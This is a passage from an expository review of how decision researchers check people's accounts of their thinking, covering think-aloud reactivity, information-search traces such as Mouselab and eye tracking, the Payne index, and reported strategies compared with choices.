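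Russo and colleagues suggest that people try harder when they know someone is listening. Multiplying is tedious, so a silent person may take a shortcut, such as picking the bigger prize, while someone whose mistakes will be on tape may do the multiplication. On this account, the transcripts would accurately record careful multiplication, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that people normally choose gambles that way. For addition, they suspect that talking used up mental capacity that people needed to add. They call both explanations speculative. They also ask whether the silent laboratory is the right standard, since some decisions outside it carry as much pressure to be right as talking to an experimenter does.

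Accuracy can also stay the same while the process changes. Russo and colleagues cite an experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti in which people who had thought aloud chose the same products as silent people, but organised their choices more around attributes and less around brands. In the phone example, people who had thought aloud would compare prices across all three phones, while silent buyers would assess one phone at a time. A check on the final choices would have missed this difference, but a record of what people looked up can reveal it. Biggs, Rosman and Sergenian (1993) used such a record in *Methodological issues in judgment and decision-making research* and found that talking affected time but not search or accuracy.

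### Reports made immediately afterwards

In the 1989 experiment, having people report their thinking after they had finished also changed their accuracy, mostly in the same direction as thinking aloud did. The participants knew they would have to report, so they may have worked more carefully or memorised a few steps to have something to say.

The later reports also differed in content. Some participants saw only their own answer while they recalled their thoughts, so they had little to help them reconstruct the steps. Russo and colleagues therefore treated any shortfall against the think-aloud transcripts as forgetting. The average number of statements fell from 17.7 to 4.6 on Raven's matrices and from 10.1 to 7.6 on addition. In the two tasks that follow a fixed procedure, people mostly forgot the early steps. They lost 82 per cent of the early inferences and 30 per cent of the late ones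 for addition, and 52 per cent of the early inferences and none of the late ones for gambles.

Other participants saw the original problem again, so they could easily work out what they must have thought. Their reports on gambles were almost as long as the think-aloud transcripts (9.3 statements versus 9.7), and their reports on addition were longer (13.3 versus 10.1). The paper's text lists the change for addition as a decrease, but its table shows an increase. Russo and colleagues suspect that people filled gaps by redoing the problem. A person who adds the columns again can describe every step correctly without remembering any of them.

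Neither comparison can settle how much people forgot or invented, because the think-aloud transcripts are an imperfect standard. People struggling with a sum may have left out steps while talking and truthfully reported them later. The samples are also small, with three people per task in each of these two conditions.

A later comparison suggests something similar about decisions. In *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis*, Kuusela and Paul (2000) found that thinking aloud produced more material than reporting afterwards, and more about the steps between seeing the options and choosing one. Reports made afterwards contained more statements about the final choice. This could be because people forget the early steps or because they use the time to justify their choice, and counting statements cannot distinguish between these explanations.

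The difference matters less for some purposes. When van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens tested an online library catalogue, the two methods revealed comparable sets of problems with the site. Either method can help a designer find out whether a button confuses people, but a psychologist studying the order in which people considered their options has more reason to prefer thinking aloud.

### What an average effect of zero leaves open

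In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) point to more than 30 additional studies and state that properly instructed thinking aloud had never been found to change the sequence of thoughts. They stress that people, especially students, tend to slip into explaining themselves to a listener, so they recommend warm-up exercises such as multiplying 24 by 36. These should produce fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four". Polished sentences suggest that the speaker has started to explain. The claim that no study had found a change is hard to reconcile with the gambles, where accuracy rose even though the instructions were proper.

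The largest body of evidence is a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best, which combined 94 comparisons of people who reported their thoughts with people who worked in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a task that about half of people solve, a correlation of that size means a difference of roughly three percentage points. According to Double and Birney's summary of the findings in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019), asking for additional information such as explanations improved performance. Both kinds of reporting tended to lengthen tasks.

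These results fit the theory well and do not contradict the 1989 experiment. Russo and colleagues also found no reliable difference in accuracy across their four tasks combined, because the gain on gambles offset the loss on addition. An average close to zero can mean that talking has no effect on any task, or that it helps on some and hurts on others. The dispute is about whether a researcher with a new task can skip the silent group. The meta-analysis makes a large effect unlikely, but it cannot rule one out for a particular task.

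Thinking aloud may still affect how well a particular group of people performs. Double and Birney describe a study in which it raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by the equivalent of 11 IQ points, although nobody had asked them to explain anything. Younger adults did not benefit, which agrees with the 1989 result for students. The older adults did no better on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. The researchers suspected that talking had helped the older adults ignore irrelevant information, but they tested this and found no evidence for it.

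Many of the studies that found no effect also have a statistical problem. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, so a small study can easily miss a real one. Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, argue that showing a method to be harmless requires an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter and then tests whether the data exclude anything that large. In their study, advanced learners of English read short texts containing invented words. Thinking aloud did not affect how well they understood the texts, but it slightly improved their recognition of the invented words.

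### Transcripts by the thousand

Small samples were common because coding transcripts by hand is slow. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated the coding and recruited 640 people to think aloud and 60 to work without being asked to talk. Participants played the Game of 24, in which they combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. With 2, 3, 4 and 5, a player might say "five plus three is eight, minus two is six, times four". A program transcribed the speech, and a language model turned each transcript into a map of the player's search. The map for this example would go from the four starting numbers to 2, 4 and 8, then to 4 and 6, and finally to 24. It would also include any dead ends the player mentioned.

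Two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts by hand, which took them an average of just over eight hours each. At that rate, all 4,947 usable transcripts would have taken 816 hours. The best of the seven language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took less than two hours and cost $74. Its maps agreed with the human ones less well than the two humans' maps agreed with each other, but the difference was often small.

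People who thought aloud solved 49 per cent of the problems, while the control group solved 53 per cent of the same problems (p = 0.067). Those who thought aloud also took longer (125.1 seconds against 117.7). Wurgaft and colleagues found no evidence that talking changed which problems were hard, since problem difficulty correlated about as strongly between talkers and controls (0.79) as between two groups of talkers (0.83).

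The difference in accuracy is about what the meta-analysis would suggest, but it doesn't show that talking was harmless. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range from no loss to a loss of about eight percentage points, so a researcher who had decided that a five-point loss would matter could not call the two conditions equivalent. Some of the loss may be due to the three-minute limit on each problem, since slower players were more likely to run out of time. The slowdown that Ericsson and Simon regard as harmless can therefore reduce accuracy when time is short.

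Many people also did not think aloud as instructed. The researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the task, even though software told people to speak up whenever they had been too quiet for 20 seconds. Russo and colleagues had advised against frequent prompting because they thought a gap in the transcript does less damage than disturbing the person's thinking.

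Gaps in the transcripts still affect what they can show. On problems that required division, players succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and the maps show no attempt at division for 47 per cent of those who failed. Wurgaft and colleagues infer that many people failed because division did not occur to them. That is plausible, but some may have considered it briefly and said nothing, and the coding may have missed others who mentioned it.

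Transcripts can also help to choose between theories of a decision, which is hard to do from choices alone. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used recordings of 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote small programs meant to reproduce each person's choices, and kept improving on the best one so far. For each person, the researchers ran this search ten times with the choices alone and ten times with the transcripts as well. They scored the programs on ten choices the language model had not seen, and kept the best program from each set of ten runs.

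Adding the transcripts improved the average score and gave a better program for about 60 per cent of the participants. For 69 per cent, the best program also belonged to a different family. The most common change was from programs that calculate the difference in value between two gambles to ones that first combine each gamble's prizes and probabilities into an overall value.

The better predictions are good evidence that the transcripts contain information about how people choose. The change of family is harder to interpret, because the language model can write a different program each time it runs. Xie and colleagues do not report how often two sets of ten runs, both based on choices alone, would end in different families, so it is unclear how much of the 69 per cent is due to the transcripts. Everyone in the study also thought aloud, so the improved programs may describe only how people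 choose when they have to talk. Russo and colleagues found that thinking aloud changed accuracy most on gambles. Giving a silent group the same 19 choices would show whether the programs fit them equally well.

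## Information-search traces and what they reveal

A transcript has gaps wherever people fall silent, and people who work in silence produce no transcript. A search trace avoids both problems because it does not depend on people reporting anything. But researchers have to infer what people did with the information they looked up.

### Four ways to record a search

The psychologist John Payne helped pioneer the method in 1976 with a board of envelopes. For the choice among three phones, the board would hold a grid of nine envelopes, each containing a card with one score. The buyer opens envelopes in any order and stops when ready to choose. The researcher records the order and counts how often the buyer opens each envelope, as Yıldırım and Taşabat (2019) describe in *Dynamic MouselabWEB*. Payne also had his participants think aloud.

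Mouselab is a computer version of the board, with labelled boxes in place of envelopes. A box opens when the cursor enters it and closes when the cursor leaves, so only one score is visible at a time. Payne and colleagues calculated that moving the mouse between boxes could take less than a tenth of a second, and concluded that the main delay is the time people need to decide where to point.

Eye tracking works without boxes. A camera follows light reflected from the cornea, and software separates fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, from the quick jumps between them. Some trackers take over 1,000 measurements a second, so a few minutes of choices can yield tens of thousands of data points per person. In an experiment described by Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, people told to deliberate made more fixations than people told to rely on intuition, but their fixations did not last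 longer.

Active information search uses no table. The experimenter briefly describes the situation, then answers and records any questions people ask. In these studies, people often never ask about probabilities, but they do ask whether they could control the outcome, for example by taking a precaution. A phone buyer might ask about the returns policy, which is not in the table of scores. A board or a Mouselab grid would not capture such questions, because the researcher chooses and labels the available facts in advance.

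### Depth, variability and the Payne index

Depth is the share of available cells that a person opens. Variability across options is how unevenly the person spreads those lookups, so it is zero for a buyer who opens the same number of cells for every phone.

The Payne index measures whether a person searches mainly by option or by attribute. An option-wise move goes to another attribute of the same phone, such as from A's price to A's camera. An attribute-wise move goes to the same attribute of another phone, such as from A's price to B's price. The index is the number of option-wise moves minus the number of attribute-wise moves, divided by their sum. It ranges from −1 (all attribute-wise) to +1 (all option-wise) and ignores moves that change both phone and attribute.

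The three strategies would leave these traces on the original phone table, if the buyer opened only the boxes each strategy needs:

| Strategy | Cells opened | Cells opened for A, B, C | Option-wise moves | Attribute-wise moves | Payne index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 3 of 9 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Elimination by aspects | 5 of 9 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Weighted adding, phone by phone | 9 of 9 | 3, 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | +1 |

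The index cannot distinguish take-the-best from elimination by aspects, but the depth of search and its variability across options each can. Search varies under elimination by aspects because a buyer who eliminates phone A on price never opens its other boxes.

Small habits of movement also affect the index, even when they don't change the rule the buyer is applying. The value of −1 for elimination assumes that the buyer goes back to B's camera after reading C's price. A buyer who stays on C and reads its camera first makes one option-wise move, which raises the index to −0.5. A buyer who uses weighted adding may go from A's battery straight to B's battery and read B's scores in reverse. If the buyer does the same between B and C, the index falls from +1 to +0.5.

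### What random clicking looks like

An index of zero means that a person has no preferred direction only if the table has as many options as attributes. Suppose a buyer moves at random from one box to any other. With three phones and three attributes, each box has two others for the same phone and two for the same attribute, so the expected index is zero. With eight phones and three attributes, each box still has two others for the same phone but seven for the same attribute. The expected index is then (2 − 7) / (2 + 7), or −0.56, which would look like a clear preference for comparing phones one attribute at a time even though the buyer moved at random.

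Böckenholt and Hynan (1994), in *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy*, studied how the index behaves under random search and warned that it could lead researchers to the wrong strategy. They proposed an alternative, usually called SM. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, used it in the following form, where m is the number of options, k the number of attributes, N the total number of moves, and o and a the numbers of option-wise and attribute-wise moves:

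SM = √N × [(mk/N)(o − a) − (k − m)] / √[m²(k − 1) + k²(m − 1)]

The term k − m subtracts what random search would produce, and the denominator adjusts for how much random searches vary. The result works like a test statistic, so values far from zero are unlikely to come from random clicking.

SM has its own drawback because it grows with the amount of search. Weighted adding on the phone table gives an SM of about 3.2. A buyer who goes through all nine boxes a second time in the same order gets about 4.4, although the direction of search is the same and the Payne index is +1 both times. SM is therefore better for judging whether a search had a direction, and poor for comparing the strength of direction between two people who opened different numbers of boxes. Payne and Bettman responded to the criticism of the older index, and Böckenholt and Hynan answered them in *Differences and similarities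 between SI and SM* (1994). By 2011, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues regarded SM as the preferred measure, but researchers still use both.

### Evidence that people change strategy

Payne and colleagues used Mouselab to test whether people adapt to a deadline. In their first experiment, 16 students made 40 choices, each among four gambles with four possible outcomes. The probability of each outcome was the same for all four gambles, so the probabilities worked like the weights in the phone table. In half the choices, a clock on the screen disappeared over 15 seconds, and then no more boxes would open. A second experiment, with ten other students, used a 25-second limit.

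| Measure | No limit → 15 seconds | No limit → 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened per choice | 35.0 → 16.7 | 37.3 → 23.2 |
| Seconds per box opened | 0.67 → 0.49 | 0.65 → 0.56 |
| Share of viewing time on the likeliest outcome | 37% → 40% | 31% → 33% |
| Payne index | −0.22 → −0.28 | No reliable change |

Payne and colleagues suggest that people facing a deadline first read faster, then concentrate on the most important information, and change strategy only if the pressure is severe. Both experiments provide strong evidence of faster reading. The evidence for a change of strategy is weaker, because the change in the index was only 0.06 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The students also spread their time less evenly across the outcomes under the 15-second limit, as they would if they were relying more on shortcuts.

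The spread of the probabilities had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, the index was −0.37 when one outcome was far likelier than the rest and −0.12 when the probabilities were similar. The second experiment found a shift of about the same size. The students shifted toward what worked well in the simulations, where a rule that looks only at the likeliest outcome is accurate when that outcome dominates. Each rule takes the same effort in both cases, so the students seem to have responded to accuracy as well as effort. The table stayed the same size, so a change in the index's chance value cannot explain the shift.

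That problem is more serious for research on task size. Payne's 1976 study found that people relied more on simplifying shortcuts as the number of options grew. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior of Bank Loan Officers* describes a similar pattern in later research, mostly on consumers, who tended to reject options quickly when they had more to consider. But adding options also pushes the Payne index towards −1 even when people search at random. A lower index in a bigger table is therefore weak evidence of a new strategy unless other measures agree. The evidence is much stronger if people also open a smaller share of the boxes and drop some options after one look.

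Later work extended these findings to choices about the future. In *Time pressure effects on decision-making in intertemporal loss scenarios*, an eye-tracking study with two options and two attributes, average SM was 0.29 without time pressure and below zero with it. *Temporal Discounting and Search Habits* found that people differed in how they searched, but each person's Payne index was very consistent across choices. Those who searched more by option also chose more often to wait for a reward (a correlation of 0.51 among 27 people). That correlation doesn't show whether the way people search makes them patient or whether patient people search differently.

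### The dispute over the priority heuristic

A search trace should be most useful when a theory specifies both what people will choose and what they will look at. The priority heuristic, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed in 2006, does both. It applies to choices between gambles. For two gambles that each have two possible gains, the steps are:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the maximum gain, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
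2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower probability of its minimum.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

Suppose someone can have $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $40. The minimum gains are $30 and nothing, so the heuristic stops at the first step and selects the certain $30. If both chances are cut to a quarter, the choice is between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $40. Both minimum gains are now zero, and the probabilities of getting nothing (75 and 80 per cent) are too close to decide it. The heuristic then compares the maximum gains and selects the chance of $40.

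People often switch in this way. Someone who weighted the value of each prize by its stated probability would not switch, because dividing both probabilities by four doesn't change which gamble is better. Prospect theory can explain the switch by assuming that people give distorted weights to probabilities. The priority heuristic explains it without any weighting. Across 260 problems, the heuristic predicted the majority's choice better than ten other shortcuts and three theories that combine prizes with probabilities.

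Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, tested whether people follow the heuristic's steps. If they do, they should, for example, open the minimum outcomes more often than the maximum ones. The heuristic explained some of the variation in how much attention people paid to outcomes, but not how often they moved between an outcome and its probability, which would make sense if they were combining the two. Pachur and colleagues counted 28 tests in the paper, of which 11 came out as the heuristic predicts, 3 went the other way and 14 showed no reliable difference.

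Pachur and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the heuristic, replied that every theory fails if researchers compare it only with the data, so they wanted to know whether a rival would fit better. In their experiment, 40 students chose between pairs of gambles in Mouselab, with eight boxes per problem. They compared the heuristic with an expectation model, in which people weight every outcome by its probability and add up the results.

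Both predictions depended on an assumption about what people do before they start to decide. Pachur and colleagues assumed that people first read all eight boxes, one gamble at a time. That produces seven moves, four of them between an outcome and its probability, even if the person then ignores the probabilities. For problems that the heuristic settles at the first step, deciding adds just one move, from one minimum gain to the other. The predictions therefore end up close together:

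| Kind of move | Priority heuristic | Expectation model | Random search | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between an outcome and its probability | 50% | 57% | 14% | 36% |
| Other moves within a gamble | 25% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| To the same item in the other gamble | 25% | 14% | 14% | 24% |

The heuristic's predictions were closer than the expectation model's to what people did on all three kinds of move, and on the other problems as well. But people made fewer moves of the first two kinds than either theory predicts, and the heuristic came closer on those only because it predicts fewer than the expectation model does. About a fifth of the observed moves changed both the gamble and the type of information, which neither theory allows for.

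The number of lookups gives a clearer test. After the initial reading, the heuristic requires two more lookups for each step, so people using it would open 10, 12 or 14 boxes, depending on where it stops. On average, people opened 13.2, 12.8 and 11.9. The number fell rather than rose, though the decline was too small to be statistically reliable. People also looked at the maximum outcomes slightly more often than the minimum ones, contrary to the heuristic.

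These results cast doubt on the priority heuristic as a description of the steps most people take, but they do not show that people calculate expectations instead. Other evidence is also divided. In Brandstätter and Gussmack's study of verbal protocols, people most often mentioned the reason that should decide the choice under the heuristic. Glöckner and Betsch (2008) tested the heuristic against prospect theory and were among the critics who argued that people do not direct their attention in the order it requires. Birnbaum (2010) designed sets of choices to separate the theories and found that most people combine attributes, while very few show the pattern of inconsistent preferences that the heuristic predicts.

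*(Re)Visiting the Decision Factory* (2019) uses the priority heuristic to illustrate how search data can help researchers sort through explanations more quickly. But researchers still argued for a long time about what the search data on this heuristic showed, partly because the heuristic does not specify how people first read the options. Birnbaum's data on people's choices gave stronger evidence that they combine information, because he did not have to make assumptions about how they read.

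### When the recording changes the search

Mouselab hides information behind boxes, which makes it slower to get and may change how people search. Lohse and Johnson compared Mouselab with eye tracking in 1996, using choices among apartments and among gambles. They found significant differences on ten measures, including what people chose. With Mouselab, people took longer to get information and searched more systematically.

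Someone who can see the whole phone table can easily glance back and forth between prices and cameras. When the information is hidden in boxes, each look requires a hand movement, so it makes sense to plan which boxes to open and in what order. Researchers treat orderly search as one sign of a strategy, but the boxes themselves may encourage it. The resulting trace might accurately record how people choose with boxes and still be a poor guide to how they choose in a shop.

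The same problem affects the experiments with deadlines. Payne and colleagues' display had 20 boxes, and people with 15 seconds opened an average of 16.7, including repeats, so they could not usually have read everything, whatever rule they wanted to use. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch argued in 2008 that earlier experimenters had mistaken this limit on reading for a limit on thinking. In their experiments, people who could see all the information at once very quickly made choices that fitted weighted adding. Glöckner and Betsch took this as evidence that people can combine many pieces of information automatically, without working through the sum step by step.

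This weakens the claim that people under time pressure turn to shortcuts because weighted adding takes too long, since how long it takes may depend on how the information is laid out. A shopper who has to open a separate web page for every specification is in much the same position as a Mouselab participant, so the result with boxes may still apply to that shopper. None of this overturns the finding about probabilities, where search shifted without a deadline and with the same boxes in both conditions.

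Eye tracking spares people the effort of opening boxes, but its records are harder to interpret. People can notice a number near the one they are looking at, so a missing fixation does not prove they missed it. They may also look at one thing while thinking about another. An unopened box is firmer evidence that a person did not see the score behind it.

### Looking something up and using it

If a buyer never opens the battery boxes and has no other information about the batteries, the actual battery scores cannot have influenced the choice. A trace can therefore disprove a report such as "I compared all the batteries". Opened boxes are much weaker evidence that the scores did influence the choice, because people do not always use what they look at.

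The psychologist Arndt Bröder criticised researchers for inferring how people combine information from how they search for it. Weighted adding shows why this inference can fail. A buyer could read all three prices first, multiply each by 0.5 and remember 3, 4 and 3.5 as running totals for A, B and C, instead of finishing one phone at a time. Adding the weighted camera scores brings the totals to 5.7, 5.2 and 5.6, and adding the weighted battery scores brings them to 7.5, 6.2 and 6.4, the same final totals as before. This buyer's Payne index can be −1, the same as for take-the-best, even though the buyer uses every score.

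Search depth would show that this buyer opened all nine boxes, but a take-the-best buyer might also open them all out of curiosity. The two search traces could be identical, but the choices would still distinguish the strategies, because one buyer would choose A and the other B.

Pachur and colleagues concluded that how often people looked at a piece of information was at most weakly linked to how much weight they gave it. The number of lookups depended more on how similar the gambles were, which makes sense if people look again at numbers that are hard to compare. Someone buying a phone may check two nearly equal prices several times and then choose based on the camera, but look only once at a large price difference that settles the choice.

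A trace is easier to interpret if we know what a strategy looks like when people are known to be using it. Pachur and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study by Su and colleagues that tested this. When people followed a weighting-and-adding strategy, they looked at all the information about equally often. When they chose freely, their search was very different. A trace recorded this way is better evidence than one derived from theory alone, because it includes the ordinary rereading and wandering that a list of steps leaves out. However, people who choose freely may still add things up, but in a less orderly way than people who are trying to follow a procedure.

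Experimenters can also intervene in the search. Glaholt and Reingold (2011), in *Eye Movement Monitoring as a Process Tracing Methodology in Decision Making Research*, controlled how much people saw of each option by using a display that responded to where people looked. They were testing the theory that looking at something helps create a preference for it. The results did not support the theory and suggested that people's eye movements reflected how they screened and evaluated the options.

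An experimenter could test whether a buyer used the battery scores by changing one and seeing whether the choice changes, as with a planted cause. An agent's tool-use log needs the same kind of test, because a record that the agent opened a file does not show that the contents affected its answer. Similarly, a probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but that information may not affect what the model does. Researchers studying people can also ask them how they decided, and Reisen and colleagues combined search records with participants' own accounts of their strategies.

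## Reported strategies set against search traces and choices

A search trace shows what information someone looked up, and their report can explain how they used it. Researchers who collect both for the same decisions can check each against the other. If the report is precise enough to predict choices, they can also check it against the choices the person made.

### Speaking while searching

In *Methodological issues in judgment and decision-making research*, Biggs, Rosman and Sergenian had people talk while looking up information on a computer that logged every lookup. The transcripts missed some of the logged lookups but gave more insight into how people used what they found. The researchers therefore recommend the log for studying what people look up, as long as using a computer fits naturally into the task. They recommend speech for studying how people use information or what they recall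 from memory.

The lookups missing from the buyer's account are errors of omission. The log is more useful for catching errors of commission, such as the buyer claiming to have compared battery scores they never opened.

Logging people's searches on a computer while recording what they say can make the speech less informative. People who searched on the computer tended to voice fewer evaluations of what they read, although practice on the computer beforehand may prevent this. Those evaluations are part of the reason to record speech, and the log doesn't contain them.

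### A rule precise enough to choose for someone

In *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008) asked each person for a procedure exact enough to choose phones on that person's behalf, which is a stricter requirement than an explanation.

In the first experiment, 37 students at a Swiss university named the features they cared about in a phone and ranked them. Each student then made 30 choices, each among four real phones, by clicking on cells in a grid to reveal information. The students learned only afterwards that they would have to describe their strategy. In an interview of about 25 minutes, the experimenter pressed them for details. Someone who rejected phones that were "too expensive" had to name a price limit, and someone who cared about colour had to give each colour a number. Screenshots of five of their choices helped them remember.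 The students earned one Swiss franc for every choice their rule predicted correctly, with a minimum of ten francs.

One student's rule was to reject every phone without text messaging and a vibrating alert, then take the cheapest of the rest, or the smallest if several cost the same. Another's was to take the phone with the most features from a list of nine. Six students' rules were incomplete or wrongly transcribed, which left 31 to analyse. Of these, 22 combined elimination with adding up scores.

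| Rule used to predict a student's choices | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The student's own described rule | 73% |
| The best of 11 standard rules for that student | 66% |
| Adding up scores (six versions) | 55–57% |
| Take-the-best (five versions) | 47–51% |
| Another student's described rule | 34% |
| Random choice | 25% |

The students described their rules after choosing, so they could have adjusted the rules to fit choices they remembered, most easily the five in the screenshots. The rules predicted 75 per cent of those five, which leaves about 73 per cent for the other 25 choices, so the screenshots seem to have made little difference.

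Reisen and colleagues based the standard rules on each student's own ranking of the features, which is also a kind of report, rather than fitting them to the choices. The advantage of seven percentage points over these rules therefore shows that the interview added useful detail, such as cut-offs, to the ranking, but not that people describe their choices better than a well-fitted statistical model would.

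The low score for other students' rules shows that the rules were personal, but it is a weak observer control because the other students were describing their own taste in phones, not trying to explain someone else's. In a stricter control, an outsider would see one student's choices and search trace and then write the rule. If the outsider's rule predicted the choices as well as the student's own rule did, the 73 per cent would show only that people can summarise their own behaviour. Students were paid for a good summary, whether or not they had followed those steps when choosing.

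Reisen and colleagues conclude that their results do not support Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about people's ability to observe their own thinking. But Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the influences on a judgment are obvious, as price and features are when choosing a phone. The experiment shows that people can describe such a decision in useful detail. It did not test whether they would notice a less obvious influence, such as a phone's position in the grid.

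### Looking at phones the rule had rejected

The students' searches fitted their rules in some ways. Nearly all the rules included elimination, which usually means comparing one attribute across phones, and 22 of the 31 students searched this way more than chance would produce, as measured by the Payne index. Students also most often opened the attributes they had ranked highest, but these were at the top of the grid, where people may look first anyway.

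The main discrepancy was that in 67 per cent of trials, students opened at least one more cell for a phone that their rule should already have eliminated.

Suppose a buyer chooses phone C from the table of three phones and reports a minimum of 7 on price and 5 on camera. The trace shows that the buyer read A's price score of 6, which fails, and then opened A's camera and battery scores as well. There are at least three ways to explain this:

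- The report is false. The buyer weighed up the phones in some other way and came up with the cut-offs during the interview.
- The report is true, and the buyer looked at the rest of A's scores out of curiosity or to get an overview.
- The buyer settled on the cut-offs only after seeing what was available. The report then describes how the decision ended but leaves out how it began.

Reisen and colleagues suggest that people may look around before deciding on a strategy, or at least on its cut-offs. They also accept that some students may have had no strategy until the experimenter asked for one.

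The extra lookups can support the report. A buyer who used weighted adding would have chosen A, which scores 9 on both camera and battery. This buyer saw both scores and still rejected A, as someone with a firm limit on price would. Looking at a rejected phone contradicts the rule only if what the buyer saw affected the choice. An experimenter could test this by varying A's camera and battery scores while leaving its price score at 6. If the buyer ever chooses A, they did not apply the price limit as reported.

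The timing of the extra lookups would help distinguish the other two explanations. A buyer who looks around before setting cut-offs, and then keeps them, should explore less in later trials, while one who is just curious might go on exploring.

In a second experiment, 27 students made 12 choices with boxes that opened under the cursor and 12 with an eye tracker and no boxes. With both methods, they looked at about 50 per cent more information than their rules required, so the boxes cannot be the whole reason for the extra search.

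The students also failed to look at about 18 per cent of the information that their reported rules required. Reisen and colleagues regard this as a fairly good match, but these omissions are harder to reconcile with the reports than the extra lookups are, because a buyer cannot apply a cut-off for battery life without knowing the battery life. Some students may already have known the information they skipped, because the display now gave brands and model names, and half the sets of phones appeared twice. Others may have described a more thorough procedure than the one they used, which would be an error of commission.

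### What people say they ignored

Economists face a similar problem when they ask people to choose between products and then ask which attributes they ignored. If someone says they ignored the price, economists usually assume that price had no effect on that person's choices. *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments* (Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues, 2017) cites several studies which found that attributes people said they had ignored could still affect their choices.

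Van Loo and colleagues tested eye tracking as a criterion instead, with 81 coffee buyers. Each made eight choices between two packets, with the option of buying neither. The packets differed in price and in four labels, such as Fair Trade and organic. The researchers classified an attribute as ignored if a buyer had looked at it too few times, and then estimated whether it had affected the choices anyway. Some of the labels classified as ignored had no detectable effect, but price still affected the choices of buyers classified as ignoring it.

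The classification was sometimes crude. In one version, a buyer who looked at the price in only three of the eight choices counted as ignoring it throughout. But Van Loo and colleagues tried six versions, and price mattered in all of them. Another version classified each choice separately and counted the price as ignored only if the tracker had recorded no look at it. Buyers may have read some prices with their peripheral vision. The tracker also lost their gaze about a tenth of the time on average, and the analysis left out looks shorter than 80 milliseconds and the first look at each screen. Someone who relied on this trace to check a buyer's statement that "price mattered to me" could wrongly conclude that it was false.

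A buyer who says "I ignored the price" may mean that they did not look at it, or that they saw it and gave it no weight. Eye tracking can directly check only the first meaning. Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2015) found in *Visual Attention and Attribute Attendance in Multi-Attribute Choice Experiments* that what people said they had attended to differed substantially from what they had looked at. Most people looked at most attributes most of the time. Yet the reports and the eye-tracking data both improved the statistical model of people's preferences, and the information in them did not overlap. This suggests that the reports contained some truth about how people used the attributes, even where they did not match the eye tracking.

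### How well a perfect report could do

The rules in Reisen and colleagues' second experiment predicted 66 per cent of choices according to the results section, or 67 per cent according to the abstract. When students saw the same four phones again in a different order, they made the same choice only 73 per cent of the time. A fixed rule cannot match both choices when they differ, so even a perfect report would lead to some wrong predictions.

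A simple model gives an idea of how many. It is only an illustration, and Reisen and colleagues did not use it. Suppose that a person follows a fixed rule with probability q, and otherwise picks one of the other three phones at random. Two choices from the same set will agree if both follow the rule, or if both depart from it in the same way:

q² + (1 − q)²/3 = 0.73

The solution is q = 0.85, so a perfect report would predict about 85 per cent of choices. The students could also decline all four phones, but adding that option barely changes the result. A rougher estimate, which needs no assumption about how errors arise, gives a maximum of 86.5 per cent, because a fixed rule could at best match every choice in the pairs that agreed and half of the choices in the pairs that differed.

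Compared with 85 per cent, 66 per cent is a respectable score. Reisen and colleagues suggest that inconsistent choices may explain many of the wrong predictions. They report the rules' accuracy separately for sets where the two choices agreed and sets where they differed, and the model shows what a perfect report would score on each:

| Repeated sets of phones | Perfect report under the model | Students' reported rules |
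|---|---|---|
| Both choices the same | 99% | 78% |
| Different choices | 47% | 40% |

When students changed their minds, their rules predicted their choices almost as well as any fixed rule could. The rules fell further short on choices that students made the same way twice. From these figures, such choices accounted for roughly half of the wrong predictions for repeated sets, and random error is a poor explanation for them. Something that the rules left out or got wrong must have influenced these students fairly steadily.

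Some of the difficulty came from decisions not to buy. Students declined all four phones in about 30 per cent of trials. Their rules predicted 53 per cent of those decisions, compared with 70 per cent of the decisions to choose a phone. People may find it easier to say what makes one phone better than another than to say when none is good enough.

The 85 per cent ceiling depends on the two choices being independent. If students remembered their first choice and repeated it, they were less consistent than they seemed, and the true ceiling is lower. Each repeated set also appeared once with boxes and once with the eye tracker, so a student could have closely followed a different strategy each time, and no single rule would describe both choices. The ceiling is only a rough guide to the first experiment, in which nobody repeated a choice or could decline.

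A rule may describe a person's usual behavior better than any single choice does. *Man versus Model of Man* examined the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who tried to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test. Statistical models of the psychologists' judgments were generally more accurate than the psychologists, even on new patients, probably because a model applies a person's usual policy every time, while a person's attention sometimes lapses. When a choice doesn't match the rule a person reported, the person may have described the rule correctly but failed to follow it.

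### Testing a report on new cases

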